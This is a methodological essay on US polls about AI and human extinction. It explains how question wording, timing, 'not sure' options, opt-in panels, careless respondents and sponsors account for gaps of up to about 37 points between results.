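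Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, randomised messages about extinction to learn what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about extinction came last of six themes, well behind jobs and children. The study ranks messages by appeal and doesn't show how any wording changes belief, since a person could fully believe a warning about extinction and still find one about children more compelling.

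Hou and colleagues provide a rough idea of how much a frightening text can change people's answers. They gave another 97 people excerpts from articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the first change was real than if there was no change. The result on loss of control, the closest topic to extinction, was inconclusive.

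The comparison had no control group, and the before and after questions on loss of control differed. Even so, reading a few pages about catastrophe seems to change people's general opinion of AI more readily than their specific beliefs about it. After an hour of talk and debate, the audience's mean estimate in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* rose by only about 6 points.

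A single sentence in a poll should persuade people less than that. But it can affect their next answer without persuading them, if they are thinking about it when they reply.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Context should matter most for non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse popularized the idea in the 1960s, after studying Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some questions, many people changed sides so often and with so little pattern that their answers looked like guesses.

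George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

These people may have answered sincerely. Someone who has never heard of the Public Affairs Act can still guess from its name that it means more bureaucracy, or something useful, and answer on that basis. That answer depends on the few words in the question and on whatever came before it, whereas a person with a settled view of abortion doesn't need such clues.

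In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 30% of respondents said they had never heard of artificial intelligence. A few minutes later, only 1% said they didn't know how worried they were that it could threaten the human race. At least 29% of the sample therefore rated their worry about a technology they had first heard of during the interview. Monmouth had given them a definition of it, so their answers weren't meaningless, but they were largely reactions to that definition.

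By January 2023, only 9% hadn't heard the term. But people can know the term without having a view on extinction. In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* poll that April, 49% had heard only "a little" about AI and 10% nothing at all. Elsey and Moss called the topic complicated and probably new to most respondents, and worried that their questions might be producing "pseudo-opinions".

Earlier questions and introductory text should change poll results less as people form real opinions. Suppose 60% of people have a settled view and the other 40% make up an answer. If 40% of the second group express concern after a calm introduction and 60% do after an alarming one, the total changes by 0.40 × 20, or 8 points. If only 10% of people made up an answer, the same introductions would change the total by 2 points.

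Americans may have begun to form opinions about AI in general. Between 2018 and 2023, the share answering "I don't know" to the question on careful management fell by 6 points. Extinction may be different. Despite three more years of news about AI, the share of YouGov's respondents who were unsure how concerned they were rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in spring 2026.

YouGov's figure could have held steady at 46% even if many people didn't have settled views by April 2023. If 1,000 people answered by tossing a coin, about half would be "concerned" in every poll, whatever questions came first. Monmouth's 2023 results are consistent with both settled and unsettled views. Worry about a threat to human existence was about the same among people who had heard a lot about AI as among those who had heard little or nothing, so uninformed answers didn't push the total up or down much.

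Asking the same people again, as in the surveys Converse studied, would help to separate the two. Dreksler and colleagues included 775 people from the 2018 survey in their 2023 sample and planned to examine how their answers had changed. People can change their minds for good reasons in five years, so a gap of a few weeks would be a better test. If most of the people who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction gave the same answer a month later, after a different set of questions, the 46% would seem much more likely to reflect real opinions.

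## How much of the gap between polls comes from timing, samples and sponsors?

Three polls of Americans by the firm YouGov between June and October 2025 produced results up to 37 points apart on AI and human extinction. In June, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In August, 16% picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction. In October, in a survey for Yahoo, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. When YouGov repeated the June question over three years, its highest and lowest results were only 10 points apart.

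Sampling, sponsorship and changes in public opinion over those years all affect the numbers, but usually less than asking a different question does.

### One question over three years

Repeating a question in the same words is the simplest way to tell a change in opinion from a change in wording. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says comparable long-run data on AI is rare, and lists two recurring YouGov surveys, one on jobs and one on machine intelligence, among the few sources.

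YouGov has also repeated its question about the end of the human race at irregular intervals. It first asked the question in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and put it to 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). The figures for March and June 2025 come from YouGov (2025). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 result from 1,110 adults. That survey was very probably YouGov's too, since the wording matches and YouGov ran an AI survey at about that time.

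| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Change from previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | −3 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | −7 |
| March 2025 | 37% | +1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | +6 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | +2 |

Most of these surveys have a margin of error of about 4 points, so two of them can differ by 5 or 6 points by chance. Chance may therefore explain the smaller changes in the table, but the fall from 46% to 36% and the later rise to 45% are too large for that.

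Answers to another YouGov question make it less likely that changes in the panel caused these swings. The share of employed Americans concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. If YouGov's panel had become less anxious in 2024 and more anxious afterwards, concern about jobs should have fallen and then risen too.

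General opinion of AI moved in a similar way to concern about extinction. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. People may have become more worried about extinction because they became more hostile to AI in general.

Expectations of more powerful AI don't seem to explain the rise in concern about extinction. In a YouGov poll published by March 2025, 60% of respondents said that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people or already was. By spring 2026, YouGov found that this share had fallen to 54%, while concern about extinction was higher than a year before.

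YouGov also changed the population it surveyed. Its polls of 3 April and November 2023 covered all US adults, while those of June 2025 and spring 2026 covered only adult citizens. This probably made little difference, because YouGov's second poll of April 2023 covered citizens and also found 46%.

A change in "not sure" answers matters more. The share who were not sure went from 13% in April 2023 to 11% in November 2023 and 18% in spring 2026. The headline percentages show slightly less concern in 2026 than in April 2023, but concern among people with an opinion was about the same, at 53% in April 2023, 48% in November and 54% in 2026. The November dip came mostly from a rise in the share who were "not at all concerned", from 17% to 23%. That share was back at 16% by 2026.

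### Liberals and conservatives in opposite directions

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's summary doesn't give a national figure, but other data allow a rough estimate.

In a survey of 2,064 US adults by CBS News/YouGov (2026), conducted that May, 27% of the weighted sample were liberals, 31% moderates and 31% conservatives. The remaining 11% fell into none of these groups. If *m* is the share concerned among everyone who is neither liberal nor conservative, the overall figure is

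0.27 × 61 + 0.31 × 44 + 0.42 × *m*

The total would be about 49% if people without a stated ideology were only as concerned as conservatives, and about 56% if they were as concerned as liberals. Concern therefore probably rose by 4 to 11 points after the spring survey, to the highest level since YouGov began asking. This estimate would be too high if people without a stated ideology were unusually likely to answer "not sure".

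The political divide had opened before September. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a reversal between the parties on a related question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did.

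Overall confidence in the Rutgers survey barely changed, remaining at 46%, so anyone who looked only at the national figure would have missed the changes within groups. YouGov's figures of 46% in 2023 and 45% in spring 2026 may also hide a rise among some groups and a fall among others.

### The polls of September 2026

An unusual number of pollsters asked Americans about AI in September 2026, after a week of alarming news. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reported. By 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Newspapers were also covering a hack by OpenAI's AI agents, and President Trump was playing down the danger.

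| Poll | Date | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | September | AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| CBS News | Published by 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
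| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |

Politico's interviews began the day after the report on Amodei's essay, so all of them followed the main events. The Economist/YouGov interviews also followed those events, and the Quinnipiac University Poll presented its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was out by 18 September, so some of its interviews could have taken place before the main events. YouGov's summary of the figures for liberals and conservatives gives no interview dates, so the rise in those figures can't be credited to that week's news.

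Even within a single month, the results differ a great deal. Three of the polls asked about something close to the end of humanity, and their national figures were 73%, 63% and, by the estimate above, between 49% and 56%. The other two asked about less specific dangers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports figures by party, and weighting them by the size of each party's support gives about 42% who called the risks of AI very serious. That is lower than the totals for destroying humanity, although the risks of AI include that danger. The obvious reason is that the 42% leaves out people who called the risks only somewhat serious.

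Counting only strong answers also brings two of the other polls within a point of each other. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned, and in Politico's, 37% saw at least a significant risk. Their headline percentages differ by 10 points, 9 of which come from people who chose milder answers. The close match may be partly luck, since one question measured concern and the other risk.

September's policy polls show how much the answer options matter when the date is the same. Politico offered two options, and 48% wanted to pause AI development while 31% wanted to continue it, according to The Express Tribune. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow development down. Some people who would choose "slow down" presumably choose "pause" when the only alternative is to continue. Like Quinnipiac,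 CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

The September news seems to have hardly changed general attitudes to AI, judging by one repeated question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said so in September. Fear of extinction could still have risen, because the warnings were about human survival and had little to do with daily life. No pollster appears to have asked an extinction question in the same words just before and just after the resignation.

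Gallup (2026), published before the September news, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had already worsened during 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical. A writer who compared a September poll with one from 2024 could easily attribute a change that had taken months to one resignation.

Pollsters also tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news. YouGov began its series days after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents British opinion "following a series of warnings" that week. If news raises concern for a few weeks and then fades, polls taken then will overstate the usual level of concern. The low figures of 36% and 37% in YouGov's series may be closer to opinion in a quiet period.

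### What happens to people who are not sure

Whether a survey offers a "not sure" option can change a headline percentage by nearly 10 points, even if people's opinions are the same. In spring 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure" when asked about extinction. The share was higher on less familiar subjects, including 30% on whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI and 46% on whether humans could ever know that an AI was conscious.

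YouGov's surveys for CBS News work differently. A yes/no question in the May 2026 survey offered no option in between, and 71% answered yes and 29% no. YouGov did the interviewing in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice to leave that option out, not from one firm having more decisive respondents.

Telephone polls often fall between these two. Interviewers typically don't read out "don't know" as an option, but they accept it if people volunteer it. Pew Research Center (2026) describes a June survey of 3,488 people that combined phone and online responses. If "not sure" isn't among the options, Pew counts phone respondents who say they don't know as "no answer", together with online respondents who skip the question. Online respondents with no view must then skip the question or pick a side, and many will pick a side.

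A change in the share of people without an opinion can also look like a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in education. The share answering "more harm" rose from 54% to 64%, while the share without an answer fell from 15% to 9% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Among people who gave an answer, the "more harm" share rose from 63% to 70%, an increase of 7 points rather than 10.

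The same adjustment explains part of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in spring 2026 and Quinnipiac's 73% in September. By the estimate above, YouGov's question would have found 49% to 56% concerned in September, so timing accounts for 4 to 11 points. If 17% or 18% of respondents were still not sure, 59% to 67% of those with an opinion would have been concerned, compared with 74% in Quinnipiac's poll. That leaves 7 to 16 points to be explained by Quinnipiac's weaker wording, its sample and its interviewing method.

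This calculation assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else if they had to choose. But people who have never thought about AI and extinction could be less worried than average, or they could become worried when an interviewer mentions it.

### Voters, citizens and volunteers

Polls of voters and polls of all adults give similar results. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, an average of about 65%, compared with 63% of all adults. Whether a poll samples voters or all adults therefore can't explain much of a 10- or 20-point gap between polls.

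How people join the sample is a more serious concern. Most of the polls use opt-in panels, including the regular Economist/YouGov poll, which interviewed 1,559 adult citizens in July 2026 (YouGov, 2026). People who volunteer for online surveys may know more about AI than the public does. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. But if a panel had 10 percentage points too many of these people, its estimate of overall concern would be too high by only about 1.5 points.

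A probability-based panel avoids relying on volunteers because researchers invite people at random. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used one for two surveys about AI in 2026, of 1,330 and 1,320 adults. Random telephone polls have the same advantage, and they have not found less fear of extinction. Monmouth's 55% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% were both higher than YouGov's results from around the same time. Both telephone polls used weaker wording, so the comparison doesn't prove that volunteer panels are accurate, but it is evidence against the idea that so many Americans appear worried because online polls rely on volunteers.

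Another weakness of opt-in panels is that some members rush through surveys to collect the payment, and some lie about who they are. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same statement to its own panel, whose members it recruits at random, and 3% of that age group agreed. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

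Careless answers, like automatic agreement, distort small percentages most. If 5% of Politico's sample had chosen the most extreme answer without reading the question, removing them would lower the share who were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity from 17% to about 13%. The share who saw at least a moderate risk would fall only from 63% to about 61%.

People who click at random have even less effect on YouGov's question about concern. It has five answers, including "not sure", and two of them count as concerned, so random clicking would make about 40% look concerned. If 5% of the spring 2026 sample had clicked at random, they would have lowered the share counted as concerned, which was 45%, by about a quarter of a point. Only a much larger group of careless respondents, or one that deliberately chose alarming answers, could create a majority.

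The Pew tests give more reason to doubt comparisons between age groups, because people who claimed to be young gave a disproportionate share of the false answers. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about extinction from AI. If a tenth of the younger group had expressed concern automatically, the share among the rest would have been (60 − 10) ÷ 90, or 56%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 26, so carelessness on that scale couldn't explain most of it.

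Pollsters handle careless respondents in different ways. Rethink Priorities excluded people who failed its attention checks. The AI Policy Institute used the results of its checks when weighting its June 2026 sample of 1,007 likely voters. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 540 people chosen at random.

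Politico reports a margin of error of 2.2 points for its poll of 2,064 people. That is the margin for a simple random sample, so it can make the poll look more precise than it is. If the weights varied as much as YouGov's did in spring 2026, the margin would be about 2.8 points. The margins of two polls are comparable only if both pollsters adjusted them for weighting.

### Who pays for the poll

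A sponsor can influence a result by choosing the question, the answer options and which number to publicise. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wants tighter control of AI, so readers have good reason to look closely at its surveys. But YouGov, which has also polled for Yahoo, CBS News and *The Economist*, interviewed voters for AIPI in 2023, and AIPI's politics don't change who belongs to YouGov's panel.

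The headline percentages of other sponsors depend on mild answers as much as AIPI's does.

| Sponsor | Headline percentage | Strongest answer only |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, advocacy group, July 2023 | 76% | 24% ("extremely concerned") |
| YouGov, polling firm, spring 2026 | 45% | 18% ("very concerned") |
| Politico, news outlet, September 2026 | 63% | 17% ("almost certain") |
| Quinnipiac, university, September 2026 | 73% | 38% ("very concerned") |

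The advocacy group's headline percentage is the highest, partly because it combines three levels of concern. But fewer people chose its strongest answer than chose the university's. Politico's headline percentage is nearly four times the percentage who chose its strongest answer, the largest ratio among these polls. "Almost certain" is a much more demanding answer than "very concerned".

Advocacy groups may also be more likely to commission a poll when they expect a useful result, and less likely to publish a disappointing one. Even published reports can leave out questions. YouGov's report on its spring 2026 survey contains 30 questions and mentions another 55 that it doesn't report. There may be an innocent reason, since firms often put questions for several clients into the same survey, but the unreported questions could have come before the one on extinction and affected the answers.

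News organisations have a different interest, because a large number about the end of the world makes a better story than a small one. Common Dreams and Landymore both presented a "moderate" risk in Politico's poll as fear or terror. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) described the same poll as about "the odds that AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", although Politico had asked how large the risk was that AI could "destroy humanity".

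Headlines about milder questions have the same problem. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Respondents were weighing harm against good, so someone who expects AI to harm them but help them more would not be in the 55%, although the headline describes that person too.

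A headline can also understate the result. In Jain's poll for *The Argument*, voters said extinction from AI was likely, but Jain's title says only that they think AI "could" end humanity.
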